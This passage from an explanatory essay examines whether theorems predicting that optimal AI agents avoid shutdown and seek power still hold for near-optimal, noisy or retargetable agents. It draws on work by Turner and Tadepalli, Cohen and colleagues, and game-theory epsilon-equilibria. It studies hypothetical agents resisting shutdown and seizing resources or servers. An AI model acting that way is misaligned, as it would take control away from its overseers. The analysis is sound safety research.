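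For a given error rate, an agent can complete more runs without error if its errors come in streaks than if they are independent. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong in streaks of ten, it starts a new streak only about once in a thousand steps, so about 90% of its 100-step runs contain no error. However, a run that does go wrong is much harder to rescue.

It is unclear from the measurements how fast success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten language models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%, which the paper attributes to agents persisting in their errors. However, the average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while a typical model with independent errors would have fallen to about 34%.

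The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that AI agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. He withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis found that the failure rate falls over the course of a task for every model it covered. On the fitted curve, an agent that completes half of all tasks of a given length completes about 20% of tasks four times as long, whereas a constant rate would give 6%. Some of the decline may come from mixing tasks of different difficulty, since an agent that has got far into a task is probably working on one of the easier ones. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, and describes a pattern in which runs either go fine or go badly wrong.

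An agent's losses also depend on whether anything catches its mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Better designs can get much better results from the same components. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) broke a task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors as they arose. Even simple voting helps. If an agent errs on 1% of steps, three copies that err independently and follow the majority go wrong on at most 0.03% of steps, which raises the chance of finishing the 100-step plan from 37% to 97%.

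### Mistaken estimates of value

Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate how much each state is worth and take whichever action looks best according to those estimates. Singh and Yee's main result limits how much such an agent can lose. If every estimate is within η of the state's true optimal value, the loss is at most

2γη/(1 − γ).

The agent might overrate the state that a bad action leads to by η and underrate the alternative by η, so it can misjudge a choice by 2η. Those states lie one step ahead, so this error is discounted by γ. If the agent makes the same mistake at every step, its losses add up to 2γη × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the bound.

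At γ = 0.9 the bound is 18η, and at γ = 0.99 it is 198η. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it pessimistic but finite, and gives the example of a 1% error in value leading to a loss of at most 198%. But with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, no policy is worth more than 100. For an error of 1% of that maximum, or 1, the bound permits a loss of 198, which is more than any policy could lose. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the estimates have to be accurate to about 0.005.

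Nobody knows η either, since measuring it requires the true optimal values. Singh and Yee noted that η can be bounded by checking how much the estimates change in one more round of updating. If the largest change is δ, then η is at most δ/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the bound on the loss introduces a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the loss is guaranteed to be at most 19,800δ.

For the robot, the bound is sometimes exact and sometimes far too cautious. The true optimal values are 10 for the bay, 9.9 for the shelves and 0 for off. If the robot underestimates the bay by 0.05 and overestimates the shelves by 0.05, the two look equally good and it may stay among the shelves permanently. It then loses 0.9 in value, exactly the 18 × 0.05 that the bound allows. The robot would switch itself off only if it estimated that being off was at least as good as being in the bay, which takes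 an error of 5 in each estimate. The action gap therefore guarantees that it never switches off if η is below 5, while the bound rules out switching off at the start only if η is below 0.5.

Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a theorem for agents with two actions. If the error in each action's estimated value is less than half the gap between their true values, the agent chooses correctly. If the gap is tiny, choosing wrongly loses little value. So if small gaps are rare, the loss shrinks faster than the error. Specifically, if the chance of meeting a gap between 0 and t is at most a constant times t^ζ, the loss is at most a constant times the error to the power 1 + ζ. With ζ = 1, halving the error divides this bound by four. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, proved a related bound for a different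 family of algorithms and showed that its exponent can't be improved.

Farahmand's probability of meeting a small gap is measured over the states that an optimal agent visits. Another term in the theorem measures how much more often the imperfect agent visits some states than the optimal one does, and the bound can become infinite if the imperfect agent's mistakes take it to states that an optimal agent never visits. Even a large gap doesn't fully protect against mistakes. As *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out, errors can spread from state to state during learning, and badly overestimating the value of a region can make even a very bad action look best. For example, a robot that has never been switched off may estimate the value of being off very poorly.

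### From a score to a prediction

Suppose a developer establishes that an agent earns at least 95% of the best possible score on some task. To predict whether the agent will avoid shutdown, the developer also needs to know what it would score if shut down. If it would score zero, it can choose shutdown at the outset at most 5% of the time. If the work is nearly done and it would keep 96% of the best possible score, it can choose shutdown every time. Similarly, to predict whether the agent will acquire a resource, the developer needs to know what it would score without that resource.

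The developer also needs to know whether the 95% applies from every state or only on average from the start, and whether the agent can recover from the mistakes that lose it the other 5%. When the gap in value between actions is smaller than the permitted loss, the developer can't predict what the agent will do from the values alone, even if they are known exactly. The developer would also need to know how the agent chooses among actions that are good enough.

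## Constructed cases in which a small shortfall reverses the conclusion

In some constructed cases, a slightly suboptimal agent does the opposite of what an optimal agent would do. These cases show which definitions of "nearly optimal" are too weak for a theorem about optimal agents to still hold, but they don't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

### Two unknown actions

An appendix to the power-seeking paper describes an agent at a fork with 10^(10^10) actions, half of which lead left and half right. The left side has two final states, and half of the left actions lead to each. The right side has three final states. One action leads to the first, one leads to the second, and all the other right actions lead to the third.

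Suppose the agent cares about its long-run average reward, and each final state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of two such rewards averages 2/3 and the best of three averages 3/4, so the right has more POWER.

Now suppose the agent starts out ignorant and learns by trying actions at random. It soon finds both final states on the left and the common one on the right, but it will never find the two rare actions, because even a trillion tries a second since the Big Bang would total fewer than 10³⁰. If this agent goes right, it gets the reward of the common final state, which is 1/2 on average.

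To describe what such an agent can really achieve, Turner and colleagues introduce a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. Suboptimal POWER is then

POWER^pol(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) × V^pol(s′, γ)],

where s′ is the state the agent reaches one step after s, V^pol is the value of continuing with the policy that pol returned, and E averages over reward functions and chance. (For γ = 1 they take the limit.) If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

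| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| POWER for a perfect agent | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| POWER for the ignorant agent | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Share of goals for which a perfect agent goes there | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Share of goals for which the ignorant agent goes there | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The agent's ignorance affects only a tiny share of its actions, but it lowers the agent's expected reward at the fork by a tenth. A perfect agent expects 5/6 there, the average of the best of five rewards, and the ignorant one expects 3/4.

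In a larger version, the loss of value is also small. There are 99 easily found final states on the left, and one easily found and 99 nearly unfindable final states on the right. The expected value is 0.995 for a perfect agent and 0.990 for the ignorant agent, a difference of about half a percent. Yet the perfect agent goes right for slightly more than half of all goals, and the ignorant agent for 1%.

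The ignorant agent still heads for the side where it can do more, so the example doesn't refute the idea that agents seek power. The agent is optimal in a smaller environment containing only the actions it knows about, and the theorems apply to it there. But an observer who counts every option, including those the agent doesn't know about, will predict the wrong direction. Counting options can mislead in the same way about shutdown. Staying on may lead to thousands of final states, but if an agent can deliberately reach only one of them, then with random rewards it is as likely to prefer being off. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random has an expected reward of 1/2 from every state in this example, so no state gives it more usable power than any other.

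### Choices that are a matter of degree

Many choices are about how much of something to do, rather than which of two separate options to take, such as left or right. In these choices, a very small loss can permit a fairly large change in behaviour.

A firm with no costs sells 2 − p units at a price of p. Its profit is p(2 − p), which equals 1 − (p − 1)², so its highest profit is 1, at a price of 1. At a price of 1.1, it earns 0.99, so a 10% error in the price costs it only 1% of its profit. A 1% error costs it 0.01%.

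The reason is that a smooth curve is flat at its peak. Near the best choice x*, the value of another choice x is approximately

V(x) ≈ V(x*) − (k/2)(x − x*)²,

where k measures how sharply the curve bends. An agent that accepts a loss of ε can therefore be off by as much as √(2ε/k). To halve the possible error in behaviour, we have to cut the permitted loss to a quarter.

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used this fact in *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* (1985). If every firm in their model maximizes profit, an increase in the money supply raises all wages and prices in proportion and leaves employment unchanged. They then let some firms keep their wages and prices fixed. If the money supply grows by 5%, each of these firms loses an amount proportional to the square of 5%, or 0.0025, but employment changes in proportion to 5% itself. Very slight carelessness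 by some firms is therefore enough to give money a noticeable real effect. This relies on those firms all erring in the same direction, since much of the effect would cancel out if some set their prices a little too high and others a little too low.

The same arithmetic applies to gathering resources. Suppose a robot that spends a share x of its time collecting spare parts achieves a value of 1 − (x − 0.1)², which is highest when x is 10%. Collecting nothing lowers its value by 0.01. A robot within 0.01 of optimal may therefore collect no parts, or may spend 20% of its time collecting them, twice the optimal share.

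This argument fails when the best choice is an extreme one. If an agent's value is the share of all available resources it controls, the curve is a straight line up to 100%, with no flat region near the optimum. An agent within 1% of optimal must then still control at least 99% of the resources. Flat optima make it hard to predict how much an agent with moderate needs will acquire, but they offer little reassurance about an agent that always wants more.

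### A loss that comes late

Because of discounting, the robot in the loading bay could quit after 21 steps and lose less than 1. That result depended on its particular rewards, but a similar calculation covers every reward function whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, so that no policy can earn more than 100, and the agent may lose up to 1% of this maximum, which is 1.

If the agent follows the optimal policy for t steps and then accepts shutdown, it gives up at most 1 per step afterward. Discounted to the start, this loss totals at most 100 × 0.99ᵗ, which first drops below 1 at t = 459. So the agent may accept shutdown at step 459, whatever its reward function is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, call this number of steps the effective horizon, because an agent mostly doesn't care what happens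 beyond it.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it is on and 0 once it is off, with a discount factor of 0.99. An optimal agent never shuts down, but an agent that is allowed to lose 1% of the optimal return can shut down in every run if it waits until step 459. Lowering the permitted loss to 0.1% only delays the earliest shutdown to step 688.

The loss is small only because we measure it from the start. Measured at step 459, the agent gives up as much as 100, which is everything it could still earn. In *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) call a tolerance *ex ante* if it is measured from the start and *contemporaneous* if it is measured at the moment of choice. Under a contemporaneous tolerance of 1, an agent can choose shutdown outright only if staying on is worth at most 1 more from that point. At γ = 0.99, this is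 an advantage of 0.01 per step.

Which standard fits an agent depends on how it makes decisions. An agent that replans at every step with the same tolerance satisfies the contemporaneous standard. If we know only that an agent's discounted reward, measured from the start, was within 1% of the maximum, we know almost nothing about what it does after step 459. This problem does not arise for the agents in the shutdown theorem, because they maximize average reward over an unlimited future and so lose as much by quitting late as by quitting early.

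### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists encountered the problem of late losses decades earlier, in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

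Suppose the same two players meet for exactly 100 rounds, and both know this. In the last round, both defect because there are no later rounds to influence. Since nothing they do in round 99 can then change round 100, they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two perfect players therefore earn 100 each, when they would have earned 300 each by cooperating throughout.

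Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The best way to cheat is to defect in the last round, which gains 2 by earning 5 instead of 3. A player who defects one round earlier gains the same 2 but loses it in the last round, and defecting even earlier is worse. So cheating gains at most 2 over 100 rounds, or 0.02 per round. If both players accept being within 0.02 per round of their best response, they can cooperate for the whole game. *Approximate equilibrium in a finitely repeated "Prisoner's dilemma"* (2024) proves that an approximate equilibrium also exists when punishment lasts only a limited number of rounds.

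The idea comes from *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980), which studies firms that repeatedly decide how much to produce. If the firms settle for responses close to their best ones, and the industry lasts a long time relative to the number of firms, a cartel can survive for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every equilibrium among such firms is close to ordinary competition, so a small tolerance doesn't always overturn the result for perfect players.

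Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, take from Radner's later work the further point that a player who tolerates a loss of 0.03 per round doesn't need to guess when the opponent will stop cooperating. Such a player can plan to cooperate until the last round and defect only then, unless the opponent defects first. If the opponent plans to stop cooperating earlier, the player misses a gain of 2 by not defecting in the round before, and loses another 1 by cooperating once against a defector. The total is 3, or 0.03 per round, however early the opponent stops. A player who defects from the first round, by contrast, can lose 198 if the opponent was willing to cooperate throughout.

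Friedman and Oprea tested this on students, who played 60-second games with changing partners. Once behaviour had settled, pairs who could switch their choice at any moment cooperated with each other close to 80% of the time. With eight rounds in the same 60 seconds the rate was about 30%, and with a single choice it was zero. In later sessions with between 2 and 60 rounds, cooperation rose as the rounds got shorter, as Radner's argument predicts. But the experiment doesn't show that the students reasoned in terms of tolerated losses. Earlier experimenters had considered altruism and concern for reputation as explanations for cooperation in ten-round games, and Friedman and Oprea regard the incomplete unravelling in those games as an open puzzle.

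#### The last round eventually arrives

Mailath and colleagues object that the gain from defecting in the last round is small only when measured from much earlier in the game. When that round arrives, the player is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 5. Defecting then gains at least 1 whatever the opponent does, so with a contemporaneous tolerance below 1, a player who doesn't randomize has to defect. The backward reasoning still applies, and both players defect in every round.

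A compromise, which Mailath and colleagues report that Radner also considered, is to average the loss over the remaining rounds. Suppose the players plan to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on. Cheating in the last cooperative round gains 2, so with a tolerance of ε, at least 2/ε rounds must remain, counting that one. With a tolerance of 0.1, they can cooperate through round 81. With the original 0.02, they can cooperate only in round 1, although the same tolerance permits a hundred rounds of cooperation if they measure their losses once instead of repeatedly.

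The objection is correct for players who reconsider at every round. Radner's result still holds for players who commit to a plan at the start, or who don't look for small improvements to their plan.

#### A small doubt about the other player

Cooperation can also return without anyone tolerating a loss. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assume that one player sees a small chance, δ, that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move. The other player is in fact perfectly rational, but defecting without provocation would reveal this, and both would defect from then on. Early in a long game, this player therefore gains more by imitating tit-for-tat, and the uncertain player does well to cooperate in return.

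Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects, which depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs above, if δ is 10% and the players are in an equilibrium that they couldn't both improve on, nobody defects while more than about 63 rounds remain, so a 100-round game begins with at least 37 rounds of cooperation. If δ is 1%, cooperation is guaranteed only while more than about 600 rounds remain, which is most of a 10,000-round game but none of a 100-round game. They note that these limits are not tight, and cooperation may well last longer.

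Even when each player knows that the other is rational, cooperation can follow if one of them isn't sure that the other knows this. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible. However, both players still defect throughout if the only uncertainty is one player's doubt about what the other earns in each round.

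These players optimize perfectly but lack complete shared certainty about each other. The prediction of constant defection therefore depends on both perfect optimization and shared certainty, and relaxing either one slightly can overturn it.

### Optimal in the limit

An agent might also perform poorly at first and become optimal with experience. Cohen and colleagues prove that this seemingly modest requirement can be fatal to the agent in a dangerous world.

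They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

as time goes on. Here h is the agent's whole history so far, V^π(h) is the value of its policy from that point and V*(h) is the best value any policy could achieve from the same point, both scaled so that the maximum is 1. The comparison starts from wherever the agent is now. An agent that has fallen into a pit with no way out counts as optimal, because no other policy would do any better from the bottom of the pit.

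The proof assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action, such as jumping off a cliff, only a finite number of times, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the agent has jumped one more time, after which every reward is the maximum forever.
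3. The agent never makes that extra jump, so its experience is the same in both environments and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the imagined environment, it forever misses a reward that was one jump away. Its value there doesn't approach the best possible value, so it isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying everything for as long as it can. If it keeps getting a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself, and each attempt has at least a 1% chance of succeeding, its chance of surviving 1,000 separate attempts is at most about 0.004%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. So with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, people and autopilots can ordinarily destroy themselves, and would lose that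 option only through a drastic loss of abilities. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average over time.

An agent that knew the environment and acted optimally from the start would stay away from the cliff. The asymptotically optimal agent's shortfall is small only in the limit, and it can reach zero because all actions are equally good once the agent is destroyed. Turner had remarked that a real robot that tried every action would soon wreck itself. The theorem shows that no exploration strategy avoids this if the agent must eventually be optimal in every computable environment.

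That requirement is the easiest part of the argument to reject. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and sensibly never tried it. An agent can also skip tests of possibilities it considers too unlikely to be worth testing, though it will sometimes remain wrong forever as a result.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. At γ = 0.9, an agent that maximizes its expected reward tests the uncertain button at the start, because a single test followed by the safe button is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing. If it tests again at step 100 and gets nothing, one more test is worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so it stops testing. If the date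 was step 1,000, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on, even though every decision it made was optimal given its beliefs.

The researchers propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help, but it is not guaranteed to become optimal.

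## Proofs that replace optimality with retargetability

The ignorant agent at the fork, the robot that quits late and the firms that sustain a cartel all contradict predictions that assume optimal behavior and allow for a small error. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem instead depends on whether an agent acts differently when someone permutes its goal, not on how well the agent achieves that goal.

### Changing the choice by changing the goal

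In the three-ending version of Pac-Man, let A be the set containing only death, and let B contain the two endings in which the player lives, the cherry and the apple. A decision procedure takes a parameter θ, here a list of three utilities, and returns a probability of ending in each set. The parameter favours A if P(A | θ) is greater than P(B | θ), and favours B if P(A | θ) is smaller.

The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B:

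if P(B | θ) < P(A | θ), then P(A | φθ) < P(B | φθ).

A utility maximizer is retargetable in this sense because, whenever it would choose death, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry. A player that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable, because permuting the utilities doesn't change what it does.

The parameter doesn't have to represent a goal or preference. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a player receives a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number saves the player, so the player is retargetable.

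Simple retargetability guarantees only that at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. For a stronger result, Turner and Tadepalli define n-fold retargetability. It requires n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ for each orbit, such that for every member θ that favours A:

- each φᵢθ favours B
- each φᵢθ is among the parameters under consideration
- two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members that favour A

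Their Theorem 3.6 states that in every orbit of such a procedure, at least n times as many members favour B as favour A.

The proof works by counting. Suppose k members of an orbit favour A. Because φ₁ is invertible, it maps them to k distinct members that favour B. Each of the other n − 1 permutations does the same. These n groups don't overlap, so at least nk members favour B.

For the maximizer with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, swapping death with the cherry turned the two fatal rows into two in which the player lives. Swapping death with the apple turns them into two other rows in which the player lives, (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10), so the player lives in at least twice as many rows as are fatal. Turner and colleagues had conjectured in the earlier paper that if one set had 500 times as many options as another, at least 500 times as many reward functions would favour the larger set, and the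 new theorem confirms this.

The ban on overlaps is necessary. A player could die on (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 5) and live on the other three rows. Either swap turns any row where it dies into one where it lives. But these six changes produce only three different rows, each of them twice, so the player still dies on as many rows as it lives on.

### The same utilities under other rules

Proposition A.11 in the paper applies the theorem to a list of decision rules. It assumes that B contains n copies of A, each of which we can get by swapping outcomes without changing the full set of options. The n-fold tendency then holds for:

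- maximizers, including those that break ties at random
- minimizers, which choose the outcome with the lowest utility
- Boltzmann choosers, which choose an outcome with utility u with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where the temperature T sets how random they are
- best-of-k choosers, which draw k options at random and take the best of them
- satisficers, which choose at random among all options that reach a threshold
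- quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction q of the options

The table gives the chance that each kind of player survives with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Each of the three middle columns covers two of the six permutations. The last column counts the permutations that favour survival, favour death or do neither.

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Survival / death / tie |
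|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Minimizer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Best of 2 draws | 44% | 67% | 89% | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Quantilizer, top half | 33% | 67% | 100% | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.995% | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 10 | 49% | 69% | 81% | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 100 | 65.0% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 6 / 0 / 0 |

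The minimizer does as badly as it can by its own utilities, yet it survives in as many permutations as the maximizer.

The satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 3. In the two permutations where death is worth 0, it always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, and it picks between them at random. The theorem still holds because it ignores ties and only requires that at least twice as many permutations favour survival as favour death. Here two favour survival and none favour death. Turner and Tadepalli's caption gives the share of permutations that strictly favour survival as two thirds for all four rules they tabulate, but for this satisficer it is one third.

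This bears on a hope that an agent content with a good enough outcome, such as a hundred paperclips, would be safer than one that wants as many as possible. Turner's answer was that most of the outcomes an agent could be content with may require it to gain power first. That is a reason not to rely on satisficing alone. But because of the four ties, the satisficer's behaviour depends heavily on how it picks among acceptable outcomes. If it even slightly prefers death when death is acceptable, the count becomes four to two in favour of death.

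#### Where optimality drops out of the proof

Theorem A.13 covers every rule in the list and many others. It applies whenever the probability of choosing from a set depends only on the expected utilities of the options in that set and of all the options available. For example, it covers an agent that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to 7, and one that flips a coin to decide whether to maximize or satisfice.

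The proof uses the same chain of inequalities as the theorem about optimal agents, with probabilities in place of values. Let φ swap A with its copy inside B. If the utilities u favour A, then

P(A | φu) ≤ P(B | u) < P(A | u) ≤ P(B | φu).

In the original proof, B was worth at least as much as the copy of A it contains because extra options can't hurt an agent that always takes the best one. The retargetability proof instead uses the fact that an agent is at least as likely to choose something from all of B as from part of it. This is true of any agent, so the proof doesn't need to assume optimality.

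#### Why the average is always two thirds

In every row of the table, the player's chance of survival averages exactly 2/3 over the six permutations. Across the orbit, each ending has each utility equally often. A rule that depends only on utilities and always picks an ending therefore picks each one a third of the time on average, and the player survives in two of the three. In the earlier variant with four death screens and two living endings, the average would be 1/3 under each of these rules.

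At a temperature of 1, the Boltzmann chooser is almost a maximizer. At 10, it still dies slightly more than half the time when death has the highest utility. Above about 10.4, it favours survival under all six permutations. By the theorem's count, more noise has then strengthened its tendency to survive, even though noise only weakens its pursuit of its goal. At a temperature of 100, moving death from the worst outcome to the best lowers its chance of survival by only about 3 percentage points. A player that ignores utilities would survive two thirds of the time under every permutation.

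At high noise, then, the tendency reflects the number of listed outcomes in which the agent survives, not the pursuit of a goal. Better optimization doesn't raise the average chance of survival across goals, but it makes survival depend more on which goal the agent has. A maximizer's utilities determine with certainty whether it lives or dies, while a very noisy chooser behaves much the same whatever its utilities are.

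### Choosing an outcome and getting there

Every player in the table always reaches the ending it picks. Real agents often make mistakes on the way, and this randomness can have the opposite effect.

Suppose Pac-Man faces ten forks in a row. At each fork, one turn leads to a separate death screen and the other leads on, and beyond the last fork there are 990 more endings. A player that picks one of the 1,000 endings at random and goes there gets past all ten forks 99% of the time, while one that picks each turn at random does so about once in a thousand games. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

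Moderate errors are enough to reverse the tendency. A player that always wants to get past the forks, but takes a wrong turn at 10% of them, succeeds in only 35% of games. Permuting this player's utilities doesn't help, because it dies in most games whatever it wants. So the theorem tolerates a lot of noise in the choice of destination, but it doesn't allow for errors made on the way there.

Unreliable control can also remove the symmetry that the theorem relies on. Suppose a player who stays alive can choose only between two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other with the chances reversed. The player still has two options that avoid death and one that doesn't. But no relabeling of the outcomes turns a gamble into a guaranteed outcome, so the theorem doesn't apply. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, a maximizer chooses death in four of the six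 permutations. When death has a utility of 9, for example, the better gamble has an expected utility of only 7.

What a retargetable agent tends to do also depends on whether permuting its goal changes its next action or its eventual outcome. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player begins at the top of a ladder and has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. A learner rewarded only for its first action is retargetable over actions, so it tends to take one of the other four and die. A planner rewarded for the final screen it reaches is retargetable over outcomes, and it tends to climb down because most final screens are available only to a living player.

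### Competence in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to examine how skilled a learning algorithm has to be. They ask whether it will train a player to leave the first room within 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so if every final screen could have any reward, a perfect planner would leave for the great majority of permutations of the rewards. But such rewards would look like random noise to a person, and training a competent player on them would be hard.

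Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider a simpler reward, which gives a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds at the end. A player that stays in the room can end with the key or nothing, while one that leaves can end with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's points can be swapped with the sword's, the torch's or the amulet's, which gives three permutations. For a perfect planner, at least three times as many permutations of the points favour leaving as favour staying.

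Real algorithms may not be able to respond to the swap. DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* and never picked up the first key, which the player needs to open a door. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that DQN agents stay in the first room however the points are distributed among the items. They expect Go-Explore, the algorithm that eventually solved the game, to be highly retargetable because it discovers distant places and remembers how to get back to them. Both conclusions are inferences from published results, and the paper reports no experiments training these algorithms on permuted rewards.

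Some learners have the tendency well before they become optimal. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses among five actions with fixed rewards. It usually takes the action that looks best so far, but 10% of the time it tries another at random. After 100 trials, it finds the best action at least 92% of the time. This is enough for the proof, so the agent favours the set of four actions over the remaining one in at least four times as many members of each orbit. After only 20 trials, the guarantee is about 40%, which is too low for the proof to work.

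Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms impress people largely because users can point them at many different outcomes, in which case better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They wrote in 2022 that training was not yet dangerous because agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers, not because they lacked a reason to. On this view, incompetence can hide a tendency that appears once the agent improves, so a developer who found that DQN never left the room would learn little about its successors.

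### Built-in bias

Even a competent agent may not be retargetable if something other than its goal favours certain outcomes. The player that always walks into the ghost is an extreme case.

Imitation is a more useful example. A network that copies human demonstrations doesn't choose by expected utility, so there are no utilities to permute. If the people it copies never take over a company's servers to finish a spreadsheet, a faithful copy won't either. Turner offered imitation as one way to escape the theorem, but it limits what the network can do. A perfect imitator of someone who can't do a backflip may not be able to do one either.

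Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution P over plans, ranks the plans by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q. The quantilizers in Proposition A.11 use a uniform distribution over outcomes, so if most outcomes require power, most of the probability in the base distribution falls on outcomes that require power. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the tendency also holds for other distributions, provided every outcome in B is at least as likely under P as every outcome in A.

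A base distribution that describes what people would do can violate this condition. No matter what the utilities are, a quantilizer chooses from a set of plans X with probability at most

P(X)/q.

Suppose people would try to seize power in one case in a million, and q is 1%. The quantilizer then does so in at most one case in 10,000, which is the human rate divided by q, and no permutation of its goal can raise that limit. If the base distribution is instead uniform over outcomes and 99% of the outcomes require power, the same formula gives a limit of 99, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

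The guarantee applies to a single draw. Turner pointed out that developers would probably draw again whenever the system produced a dull plan. Suppose one plan in a million is impressive and safe, one in a million is impressive and seizes power, and the rest are dull. If the two impressive kinds score equally well, developers who keep drawing until they see an impressive plan will get one that seizes power half the time.

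### Whether the tendency appears after a finite time

Many procedures approach the optimum without reaching it. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates its estimate of each state's value using its estimates for neighbouring states. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a sequence of procedures converges to one with an n-fold tendency, then "under rather mild conditions" every procedure from some point in the sequence onward has the tendency too. If they are right, theorems about optimal agents would also apply to agents that had trained for long enough.

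Without those conditions, ties would make the conjecture false. For example, a procedure could ignore its goal and, at each time t from 3 onward, choose from the small set A with probability 1/2 + 1/t and from B otherwise. In the limit, it chooses from each set with probability 1/2, so every member of every orbit is a tie. The limit then satisfies the definition of an n-fold tendency for any n, because zero members favour either set and zero is at least n times zero. But at every finite t, every member favours A, though by a margin that shrinks towards zero.

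For a single orbit, it is enough that the limit contains no ties. An orbit has finitely many members, so there is a smallest difference g between the limiting values of P(A) and P(B) among them. Once both probabilities are less than g/2 from their limits for every member, each member favours the same set as in the limit, so the count is the same.

We can even allow some ties. If b members favour B in the limit, a members favour A and z are tied, the worst that can happen is that all the ties turn into small preferences for A. The tendency therefore survives if

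b ≥ n(a + z).

The maximizer with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 passes this test for n = 2, since b is 4, a is 2 and z is 0. The satisficer with a threshold of 3 fails even for n = 1, since b is 2 and z is 4. A training process that converges to such a satisficer could therefore favour death in most permutations forever.

These conditions give each orbit its own waiting time. To get one time that works for all orbits, we also need a gap above some fixed size and convergence that is equally fast everywhere. Value iteration doesn't provide this when rewards can be any real numbers. At γ = 0.9, its largest error shrinks by at least 10% per round. If the error starts at 10, it can take 29 rounds to fall below half an action gap of 1, and 94 rounds to fall below half a gap of 0.001. Since two options can be arbitrarily close in value, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every reward function.

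We therefore need the margins, which the theorem's count leaves out, to apply the theorem to an agent that is only approaching a procedure with the tendency.

### The dispute over counting

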